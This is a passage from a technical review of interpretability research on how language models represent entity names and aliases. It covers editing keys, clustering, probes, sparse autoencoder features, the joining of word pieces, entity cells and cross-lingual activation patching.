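A cosine of about 0.9 for a name in a new prompt is hard to reconcile with whitened scores as low as 0.2 for a name after irrelevant text. The models differ, and 512 random tokens may change a key more than a question does. Another cause, according to Liu and colleagues, is that whitening can magnify slight differences between keys.

To test this, they edited facts into the models and measured how much the edit's effect on the layer's output changed when they reworded the prompt. With the usual matrix $C$ in the editing formula, the change averaged about 26.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. It fell by a third, to 17.4, when they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, which removes the whitening. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell by about 15%, from about 2.6 to 2.2. Whitening therefore seems to amplify differences between prompts, though not enormously. Replacing $C$ also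 changes the size of the edit, which may explain some of the reduction.

Their mathematical argument for a much larger effect doesn't work. It assumes that the difference between the original key $k_o$ and the key from the reworded prompt, $\tilde{k}$, is at right angles to the original key after whitening:

$$k_o^{T} C^{-1} (\tilde{k} - k_o) = 0$$

But this is equivalent to $k_o^{T} C^{-1} \tilde{k} = k_o^{T} C^{-1} k_o$, which means that the normalised whitened similarity is exactly 1. The edit would then affect both prompts equally and there would be no change to explain, so the evidence for amplification comes from the measurement rather than the derivation.

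Even so, the measurement is a reason not to conclude from low whitened scores that the model can no longer identify the subject. The whitened score is what matters for an edit, but it may be a poor measure of the model's ordinary recall.

The results of Duan and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues show that keys are stable when the name stays the same, and that most subjects have well-separated keys. Neither group used aliases, so the results don't show whether Yan and colleagues' low scores for rephrased names would recur in newer models.

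### Prompts that look alike

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, studied whole prompts instead of subjects. They asked whether a prompt is closer to its own paraphrase or to an irrelevant prompt that looks similar. For example, they compared "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" with the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and the irrelevant prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is".

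For each layer, they averaged the output of the feed-forward block (the MLP) over all tokens, or used a dedicated sentence vector where the model had one, and then compared Euclidean distances. At layer 2, the irrelevant prompt was closer than the paraphrase in 46% of cases in T5-small, 11% in Llama-2-7B and 10% in GPT-2 XL. The share was higher in the middle layers, where they suggest attention has mixed information from different tokens.

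Rizwan and colleagues call this lexical bias, a bias towards prompts that share words. But shared words can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrases and the irrelevant prompts had the same average word overlap with the original (0.3 by the paper's measure). In the Pittsburgh example, each shares five of the original's six words, but only the irrelevant prompt keeps them in the same order and ends in the same word. A bias towards shared word order would fit this example better, and would also fit the large effect of shuffling on keys.

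In Llama-2 and GPT-2 XL at layer 2, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the irrelevant prompt was in about nine cases out of ten, even though the irrelevant prompt had the same form as the original. But the paraphrase also calls the subject by the same name as the original, so this may only mean that a shared name such as "Pittsburgh" usually affects similarity more than a shared sentence pattern. Using an alias in the paraphrase would make the test harder.

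Rizwan and colleagues then trained a small two-layer network on the layer-2 vectors of 1,000 examples to move paraphrases close together and irrelevant prompts far apart. On 500 new examples, the share of cases in which the irrelevant prompt was closer than the paraphrase fell from 46% to 6.4% in T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% in GPT-2 XL and from 11% to 0% in Llama-2-7B. The original vectors must therefore have contained most of the information needed to separate paraphrases from irrelevant lookalikes, even in cases where the lookalike's vector was closer.

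## Clustering and probing studies of entity mentions

Even when two names for a subject have dissimilar vectors, some part of both vectors may still identify the subject. Clustering and probing studies look for such a part, usually using labels for the entity each name refers to. Sakata and colleagues found that in larger models, mentions of the same entity (individual occurrences of its names in a text) mostly group together even when the names differ. Their method probably exaggerates the grouping, though not enough to account for all of it.

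### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata and colleagues took their mentions from ZELDA, a collection of texts in which each mention is labeled with its entity. After dropping very long sentences and entities with fewer than five examples, they had about 164,500 sentences containing 24,289 distinct names for 7,877 entities. They ran these through GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They fed in each sentence twice so that the vector at the name's last token could also reflect the words after the name.

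They then reduced each hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama-2 7B) to 20 numbers and averaged the reduced vectors of each entity to get its centroid. They assigned each mention to the cluster with the nearest centroid. If a model represents an entity's different names similarly, most mentions of that entity should be assigned to its cluster.

Two scores measure how well this works. Suppose there are five mentions of Slovenia and five of Slovakia. Four of the Slovenia mentions land in Slovenia's cluster and one lands in Slovakia's, while two of the Slovakia mentions land in Slovenia's cluster by mistake. Slovenia's cluster then has six members. Its purity is the share that belongs to its most common entity, 4/6 or 0.67. Its inverse purity is the share of all Slovenia mentions that landed there, 4/5 or 0.8. F1 combines the two:

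$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.8}{0.67 + 0.8} \approx 0.73$$

Purity falls when a cluster mixes mentions of different entities, and inverse purity falls when mentions of the same entity are spread across clusters. A model can't get a high F1 by putting every mention in one cluster, because purity would be very low.

Sakata and colleagues measured how much an entity's names vary by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of names. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one letter out of five, so they score 0.2. Names with almost nothing in common score close to 1. They plotted F1 against this score and took the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the average F1 across all degrees of variation.

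### Results for varied names

| Representation | Best AUC for varied names | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0.84 | 6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.83 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 4 and 6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.82 | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 6 |
| FastText | 0.61 | none |
| One random vector per name | 0.41 | none |
| A new random vector for every mention | 0.00 | none |

FastText is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. The four larger models clearly outperform it, while GPT-2 is only 0.05 ahead.

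In Llama-2 7B, the AUC rose from 0.29 at layer 0 to about 0.82 at layers 7 and 8, then fell to 0.64 at the last layer. Layer 0 did worse than assigning each name a random vector, possibly because its vector depends only on the name's last token, and many different names end in the same token. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the AUC falls in later layers because predicting the next word interferes with identifying the entity.

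They also tested the reverse problem, where one name can refer to several entities, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 and was still 0.88 in the last layer. So the late layers still separate different entities that share a name, but they are worse at grouping different names for the same entity.

At layer 5, the layer where Yan and colleagues found low similarity between the keys of aliases in LLaMA-2, the AUC for varied names was already 0.81. It therefore seems unlikely that those keys were dissimilar only because the model had not yet worked out what the names referred to. (The comparison isn't exact, since the clustering used hidden states, not keys.)

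All the models did noticeably worse on entities with a variation score above 0.8. One is the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", for which Llama-2 7B had an F1 of only 0.5.

The scores may also hide failures on rare aliases, because every mention counts equally. If 95 of 100 mentions of a country use "Slovenia" and five use "Republic of Slovenia", the centroid will sit close to the short name. Even if all five mentions of the long name landed in other clusters, the inverse purity would still be 0.95.

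Some of the larger models' lead may also come from the surrounding sentence rather than from any learned link between the two names. A sentence about Spanish basketball gives strong clues about which team "Taugrés" is, and the doubled input lets the vector at the name include all of them. FastText has no access to these clues. Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder would show how much the sentence contributes on its own.

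### Whether the method creates the clusters

Sakata and colleagues reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions because their F1 score becomes unreliable in high dimensions. Random vectors, which contain no information about entities, scored 0.01 in 20 dimensions but 0.99 in 4,096, higher than any of the language models.

This happens because each mention is included in the average that defines its own centroid. If an entity has five mentions, each a random vector of squared length $d$, these vectors are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space. Each mention makes up a fifth of its own centroid, so its squared distance from that centroid is about $0.8d$, compared with about $1.2d$ from the centroid of any other entity with five mentions. Almost every random vector is therefore assigned to the right cluster. In 20 dimensions, chance differences in distance outweigh this advantage.

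The reduction solves that problem but may make two names for an entity look alike even if the model never linked them. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. Suppose the vectors for "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" are at right angles and have equal lengths. LDA could pick the direction halfway between them, along which both names have the same value. The usual safeguard is to choose the directions on some of the data and score the rest. Sakata and colleagues describe an 80/20 split for a separate probe, but none for LDA or the centroids. Their random vectors can't reveal overfitting either, because they generated the vectors directly in 20 dimensions instead of passing longer ones through LDA.

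Overfitting is unlikely to account for the whole result. LDA applies one linear map to all the vectors, and a linear map with 4,096 inputs can send at most 4,096 independent vectors to arbitrary positions. The data contain 24,289 distinct names in many contexts, so LDA can't position each name separately to fit its label. LDA also had the same labels and the same number of dimensions at layers 8 and 32 of Llama-2 7B, yet the AUC was 0.82 at one and 0.64 at the other, so the hidden states themselves must differ between the two layers.

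The comparison with FastText is less fair because its vectors have only 300 dimensions, which gives LDA less room to overfit. Over all mentions, not just those of entities with varied names, FastText had an F1 of 0.85 in 20 dimensions and Llama-2 7B had 0.91. The words in the name alone are therefore enough to get most of the overall score, so the scores for varied names are much better evidence of a shared identity signal.

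The separate probe was a linear classifier that predicted the entity from the same 20 numbers. Its F1 was around 0.9, peaking about a fifth of the way through the layers. The data was split by mention rather than by name, so the names in the test set had probably also appeared in training. The probe could have learned to give "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" the same label even if their representations had little in common. A better test would train the probe on some of an entity's names and test it on the others.

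Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model could use these vectors. They replaced the X in "Does X refer to A or B?" with the vector for a mention such as San Diego, and offered a similar entity, such as San Francisco, as the alternative. With vectors from an early layer, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But its accuracy on an entity was only weakly correlated with how well the clustering had separated that entity (0.18).

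*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on entity labels, using 200 common nouns in three small models. The models read a description of an object without its name, followed by "This object is called". The vector at "called" was then compared with the vectors of the right name and ten other names, using a corrected form of cosine similarity with no training. It matched the right name better than chance in all three models and for all three kinds of description. A second method of reading the name from the same vectors stayed near chance. Because a prompt ending in "called" pushes the model to predict the name, the match may reflect that prediction rather than a shared representation of the object.

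### How a shared signal fits with low similarity

Finding an identity signal doesn't contradict the low similarity between keys. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two names of one subject, each made up of a shared identity component $s$ and a remainder:

$$a = s + r_a, \qquad b = s + r_b$$

Let $s$ have length 1, let both remainders have length 3, and let all three be at right angles. The only part that $a$ and $b$ share is $s$, so their dot product is 1. Each has squared length $1 + 9 = 10$. Their cosine similarity is therefore

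$$\frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The identity component is the same in both vectors, so a probe that measures only the component along $s$ gives 1 for each. If another subject's vector has no component along $s$, the probe gives 0 for it and can tell the subjects apart perfectly. The cosine is low only because it also includes the remainders.

If these are keys after whitening, the normalised whitened similarity is also 0.1. A shorter remainder, with a length of about 1.5, would give 0.3. So the scores below 0.4 that Yan and colleagues found for most aliases are compatible with an identity component that survives intact. They are equally compatible with a shared component that only marks both names as European countries. Clustering helps to tell these apart because each mention has to be closer to its own entity than to thousands of others, many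 of them of the same kind. (The nearest neighbour of Tesla, Inc. was Nissan.)

A real identity component won't be this clean, since context and wording can also shift a vector along $s$. A probe can show that the representation contains the information, but not that later layers use it.

The spelling of the name probably accounts for part of the remainder. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the hidden state at a name's last token and trained one extra input vector to prompt the model to write out the name from it. With no other context, the best models reproduced the exact name for up to 65% of entities, compared with 9% for random three-token sequences, so the last token's hidden state doesn't simply store whatever comes before it. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than how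 many tokens it had.

If a model can recover whether it read "NYC" or "New York City", the vectors for the two names must differ, even if the model fully connects them. Morand and colleagues counted "New York City" as an error when the input was "NYC", and note that wrong answers were typically close in meaning to the right name. Both observations fit a vector that contains the subject's identity and some of its wording.

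### Probes for whether a statement is true

Other probes test whether a statement is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured how well such probes work when the presentation of a statement changes. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and statements from four datasets. One dataset, True-False, has simple claims about things like cities and animals. In the other three, they paired questions with right and wrong answers.

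They changed the statements in five ways:

- typing errors
- stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation, which also reverses whether the statement is true
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden state at the statement's last token. As a third method, they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. AUC here has its more common meaning, the chance that the method ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

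On the unchanged True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC generally fell as the changes made the text less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of a line relating AUC to perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. The slopes for the neural-network probe differ greatly between models:

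| Model | True-False | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

The slopes are in standardised units, so −1.53 isn't the amount of AUC lost. They only show which models decline faster.

Gemma's slopes may be flat because the linear probe never learned to separate true from false, rather than because the model's representations are robust. Most of its slopes with that probe were exactly 0.00 with no measurable error. The steep decline in the 70B model also depends on the method. When Haller and colleagues asked the model directly, its slope on True-False was −0.37, less steep than the 8B model's −0.64. The 70B model's longer hidden states may make it harder to train a probe on noisy text.

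Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each changed version of the data, so a low AUC can't be explained by the probes having seen only ordinary text. It suggests instead that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart from the hidden states. Negation had no effect on the two trained probes. Translation sharply lowered the AUC even though the text stayed predictable, but translation errors might explain some of the drop.

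These results concern whole statements, not subjects. A typing error can affect any word in the statement, and a model might still recognise Slovenia but fail to represent whether the claim about it is true. Haller and colleagues also didn't test natural paraphrases, which they consider hard to generate reliably, so the results can't show how an ordinary alias affects the representation.

### Probes on paraphrased text

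Two studies from 2026 did use paraphrases, with opposite results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty" direction in models from five architectures. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones, barely better than guessing. Unlike Haller and colleagues, this study kept the original direction instead of training a new one, so the information could still have been present in another direction. The size of the change made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.59 after swapping words and 0.58 after translating the question into another language and back. If rewording alone caused the failure, larger changes would probably have lowered the AUC more.

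*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe for correct answers in Qwen2-7B kept an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. But these paraphrases only added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the unchanged answer, so the test is closer to adding irrelevant text before a name than to replacing the name with an alias.

The effect of rewording on a probe also depends on the model. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of the answer options a probe had to predict, for example "Yes" and "No" instead of "True" and "False". Llama-3.1 was robust to this, but Gemma-2's results varied substantially, especially in its earlier layers. Translating the query into Spanish or Italian lowered Gemma-2's score by about 12.5 points on average on a 100-point scale, while Llama-3.1's score fell only with Italian, by 6.7 points.

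Context can change what a direction means even when the wording stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened for topics relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information mostly stayed the same.

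### Sparse autoencoder features under paraphrase

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers train it without labels, then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. If a model had one feature for Slovenia that was active whichever name a text used for the country, that would be clear evidence that the representations of those names share an identity component.

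*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) introduced a way to test such stability. A language model writes texts similar to those that activate a feature, and the test measures how often the feature is active on the new texts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using SAEs that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, common features stayed active after a paraphrase at a rate of 0.998 in a small SAE and 0.956 in a larger one. The rates for rare features were only 0.650 and 0.585, and the larger SAE's rate was 0.467 on a separate set of texts. Results for rare features differed widely between models, with rates of about 0.65 in Gemma-2-9B and between 0.93 and 0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

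Many of these losses come from the cutoff. A feature that ranks just inside the top $k$ can drop out after a tiny change in its score, even when the hidden state has barely changed. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, even though the SAE reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. Part of the instability therefore comes from the SAE rather than the language model.

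This study probably provides little evidence about features for individual entities. Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a text and classed features active on 0.5% to 5% of their data as rare. They left less common features out of the averages, almost certainly including any feature specific to Slovenia.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in a task where a model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The model still solved the task, and switching off individual SAE features had similar average effects before and after the change, though the effects of particular features varied. The people's names stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether a feature for a person would respond to another name for them.

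## Intervention studies of how a name becomes an entity

Intervention studies test whether a model uses the information in a vector by changing the vector while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. A probe can't test this, because it may find a subject's identity in a vector even if the model never uses that information. Most intervention studies copy a hidden state from one run into another, a method called activation patching, of which causal tracing is an example. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector for "Germany" with the one for "Slovenia" while a model is completing a sentence about Germany's capital. If the model then answers "Ljubljana", the copied vector contains what later layers need to identify Slovenia. A similarity score can't establish this, because it compares vectors without running the layers that use them.

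### How early layers join word pieces

A name that takes several tokens has no starting vector of its own, so the model has to build one from the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, describe two steps, mainly in Llama-2 7B:

1. Attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. In 5,571 two-piece words, the last piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers. After that, attention fell by up to 90%.
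2. The MLPs at the last piece then add a vector for the whole word, which gradually takes over the hidden state.

To check whether a hidden state represents a whole word, researchers split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". The model's vocabulary already contains a vector for "cats", so they could test whether the hidden state at "ts" matched that vector better than any other token's. They did the same with words they had misspelled by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter.

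Words that always take several tokens have no such vector to compare with, so the researchers put each word's hidden state into the prompt "Repeat this word twice" and checked whether the model wrote the word.

| Input to Llama-2 7B | Success at the best layer | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split into 2–5 pieces | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typing error | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
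| Word that always takes several tokens | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of multi-token words that were never recovered may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon". The 100 tokens of original text before each word may have helped recovery, but the results were only slightly lower without them.

They also tested whether the second step matters by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removing the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

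A further experiment connects this to facts. They asked for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Name split, MLP outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

Recall mostly still works when a name is split into different tokens but spelled the same, and it depends on the MLP outputs that supply the whole name. A split name is easier to handle than an alias, though, because the model only has to recover a familiar spelling.

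Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that models join a name's tokens. They trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, then tested them on CounterFact subjects. At the last subject token, the probes' accuracy dropped quickly across the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both words would be hard to identify after the early layers. The effect was much weaker at the first and middle subject tokens. Single words split into several tokens showed the same pattern as multi-word names, which suggests that models join both in a similar way.

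If a vector loses information about a name's word pieces, it has less spelling information to distinguish two names for the same subject. But some information about the wording must remain, since Morand and colleagues could often recover the exact name from the last token's hidden state. Perhaps it survives in a form that linear probes for single tokens can't read. The model might also infer the usual name from the subject's identity, which would explain why it sometimes wrote "New York City" for "NYC".

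### Which layers do the joining

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the two steps more precisely by comparing pairs of split words that share a piece. For example, "po" + "or" (poor) and "err" + "or" (error) share their last piece. Llama-2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly, as measured by the cosine similarity between the split and unsplit word at layer 30 of 32. Both runs start from the same vector at "or", so any difference between them there must come through attention.

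When they copied the attention output of layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one, the failed run moved towards the successful run's word ("poor" in this example), closing 53% of the gap on average. (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.) For pairs that instead share their first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

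Twelve models from eight families showed the same division of labour. The number of layers needed to join a word's pieces depends on the model and on how many pieces there are. In Llama-2 7B, the hidden state at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text took 5 to 10 layers even for two-piece words.

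Yan and colleagues found low similarity between aliases, but this may depend on where they read the keys, at layer 5 of LLaMA-2. By that layer, the model has probably finished joining "Sloven" and "ia" but may still be combining the tokens of a longer name. Busigin and Pinter caution that they tested only words that also exist as a single token, which excludes most names.

Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP retrieves a stored vector for the word, whereas Busigin and Pinter think it computes one by continuously combining the pieces. Busigin and Pinter base their view on an experiment in which they scaled the layer-1 MLP output up and down, and the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, with no threshold. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because scaling a retrieved vector could also have a smooth effect. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", with several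 vectors contributing to one word. The difference matters for aliases because a lookup could return the same stored vector for two names, while combining different pieces would produce matching vectors only if the model had learned to make them match.

### "Sloven" + "ia" and "ia" + "Sloven"

These two steps explain why shuffling a name changes its vector so much. The key is read at the last position, but shuffling changes both the token there and the text before it:

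| Position | Normal order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Sloven", no piece before it | "ia", no piece before it |
| Last (where studies read the key) | "ia", preceded by "Sloven" | "Sloven", preceded by "ia" |

In the normal order, the last position starts from the vector for "ia", and attention adds information about "Sloven". In the shuffled order, it starts from "Sloven", and attention adds information about "ia". Leaving aside normalisation and other layers, the inputs to the MLP at the last position are

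$$x_{\text{normal}} = e(\text{ia}) + a(\text{Sloven}), \qquad x_{\text{shuffled}} = e(\text{Sloven}) + a(\text{ia})$$

where $e$ is a token's starting vector and $a$ is what attention brings over from a token. If attention copied starting vectors unchanged, $a$ would equal $e$ and the two sums would be identical. But attention transforms what it copies, and Busigin and Pinter describe its contribution as a weak nudge towards the right word. The MLP therefore receives different inputs even though the same two pieces went in.

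Comparing other positions doesn't help, because no position in one string has both the same token and the same preceding text as a position in the other. The vector at "ia" contains information about "Sloven" only in the normal order, and the vector at "Sloven" contains information about "ia" only in the shuffled order.

The final piece of a split word can greatly affect what the model predicts, even when the spelling doesn't change. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2 predicted almost the same next words as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word ("draft", "diet"). The second split keeps a meaningful word intact, but the full meaning has to be available at the last position, which holds only "d".

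Models also distinguish real words from invalid combinations of pieces. Kaplan and colleagues made 10,000 nonwords by mixing pieces from different words, keeping pieces that typically start or end words in those positions. A simple classifier using the last token's hidden state could barely separate these from real words in the first few layers of Llama-2 7B. Its accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. With the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

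Low similarity for shuffled names is therefore what one would expect from a model that joins pieces properly.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that identify an entity. Each entry of a key is the activation of one MLP neuron. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. An entity cell is an MLP neuron whose activation at the end of a name is high and steady, whatever the prompt asks about the entity.

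To find these cells, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Neurons differ in their usual activations, so they first measured each one's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 generic prompts, then converted its activation $a$ at the name's last token to $z = (a - \mu)/\sigma$. The stability score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

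with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. Suppose a neuron has $z$ values of 9 and 11 on two prompts. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so it scores 100. A neuron with values of 5 and 15 has the same mean but scores only 20. Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons in all layers and took the highest-scoring one as the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons for 200 popular entities were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw". Yona and colleagues point out that they searched every layer, so the search did not force the neurons to be early. However, the score may favour early layers, where attention has mixed in little of the rest of the prompt and activations at the name therefore vary less. They also used only two prompts per entity, so a few of the roughly 500,000 neurons could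 look steady by chance.

The interventions are better evidence that the cells matter. Suppressing a cell meant multiplying its activation by a factor as low as −3. Suppressing the Barack Obama cell reduced recall for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale based on the probability of the right answers, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities. A factor of −3 makes the cell write the reverse of its usual output at three times the strength, whereas a factor of 0 would only switch it off. The large drop therefore shows that the cell can block recall, but not that recall requires it.

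They then tested whether activating a cell could supply a missing name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the hidden state there to the average for all entities, and activated one entity's cell. The 131 entities had 262 questions, of which the model could answer 109 when it had the real name. A question counted as answered if the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions. On those 109 questions, the results were:

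| Intervention at "X" | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity vector only | 1.8% |
| Cell of the wrong entity | 1.8% |
| Cell of the right entity | 63.3% |

This is strong evidence that the cells carry information about particular entities and later layers can use it. But Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's difference from the average by up to 200, choosing the factor that worked best for each entity. They acknowledge that this may make the result optimistic. An amplified cell may also do more than the same cell does in normal use.

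### Whether other names activate the same cell

For Barack Obama, most changes of spelling and phrasing gave the same top neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The last two cases are more informative because the shared neuron can't simply reflect a common final token. The FBI's two names end in different words, and the different scripts share no letters.

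Three famous entities are a small sample, however, and the cells don't always separate one entity from another. The list of all 200 cells in Qwen2.5-7B includes some entities that share a cell:

- Madrid and Atlético de Madrid
- Troy and Helen of Troy
- Japan and the Empire of Japan

The names in each pair end in the same word, so some cells may respond to that word rather than to the entity. In that case, both "Republic of Slovenia" and "Bank of Slovenia" might activate the cell for "Slovenia". This isn't a general rule, since "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different cells. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" also have different cells, although both concern the same figure.

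The evidence is weaker in most other models. Instruction tuning made little difference: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had early cells, but with less consistent effects. In models from other families, far fewer cells passed:

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, passed activation | Same top cell for other surface forms |
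|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | most forms of the three names tested |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

These models may spread an entity's identity over many neurons, in which case a search for single neurons would miss it.

Even a perfectly reliable entity cell would barely change the similarity between two names' keys. A key in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 entries. Suppose the entries are uncorrelated and average zero, and that both names activate the same cell ten standard deviations above its mean. That cell adds $10^2 = 100$ to their whitened similarity, while a key's similarity to itself averages 18,944. The normalised score therefore rises by only about 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance variation. So two names can activate the same cell, and the model can use that cell to recall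 facts, even though the names' keys look unrelated.

### Swapping hidden states between languages

A word and its translation are different names for the same thing, often with no letters in common. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024) tested whether a model can use one's vector in place of the other's. They gave Llama-2 7B a prompt with five example translations from French to Chinese, followed by a new French word, such as the one for "lemon". They then replaced the hidden states at that word's last token with those from a German word with a different meaning, such as the one for "book".

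The model usually answered with the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement of states started at any layer up to 15 and continued through the last layer. In later layers, the end of the prompt already contained the necessary information from the original word. The vector for the German word must therefore identify the concept in a form that the model can use in a French-to-Chinese task.

A model could still achieve this by storing "book in German" and translating from each language in a separate way. To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts. This raised the probability of the right answer. If each vector were tied to its language, the average should have been a confusing mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain. They found the same improvement in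 five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B.

A shared identity component would explain this result. Take five vectors like the two in the earlier example, each made up of the same identity component $s$ (length 1) and its own remainder $r_i$ (length 3), all at right angles. Their average is

$$\bar{a} = s + \tfrac{1}{5}(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5)$$

Averaging keeps the identity component at its full length but shrinks the combined remainder to $3/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.3. This raises the cosine between the vector and $s$ from 0.32 to 0.60, which makes the identity easier to read.

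Dumas and colleagues used simple, common words rather than named entities, and they acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. Translation also requires a model to separate a word's meaning from its form, while recalling a fact may not.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied factual recall in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They copied the vector at the end of an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", to the end of a prompt in another language, such as "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). At certain layers, the models often named Germany's capital in English. In these cases, the copied vector supplied the output language and the Spanish prompt supplied the country.

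This suggests that a request formed in English can extract a fact from a representation built from "Alemania". The evidence is indirect because the researchers never moved the country's own vector. They also used only facts that the model recalled correctly in the language concerned, so the results don't show how often a foreign name fails to retrieve the same knowledge. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) suggests that this sometimes happens, because putting the English name in place of the local one, or next to it, improved both recall and consistency between languages.

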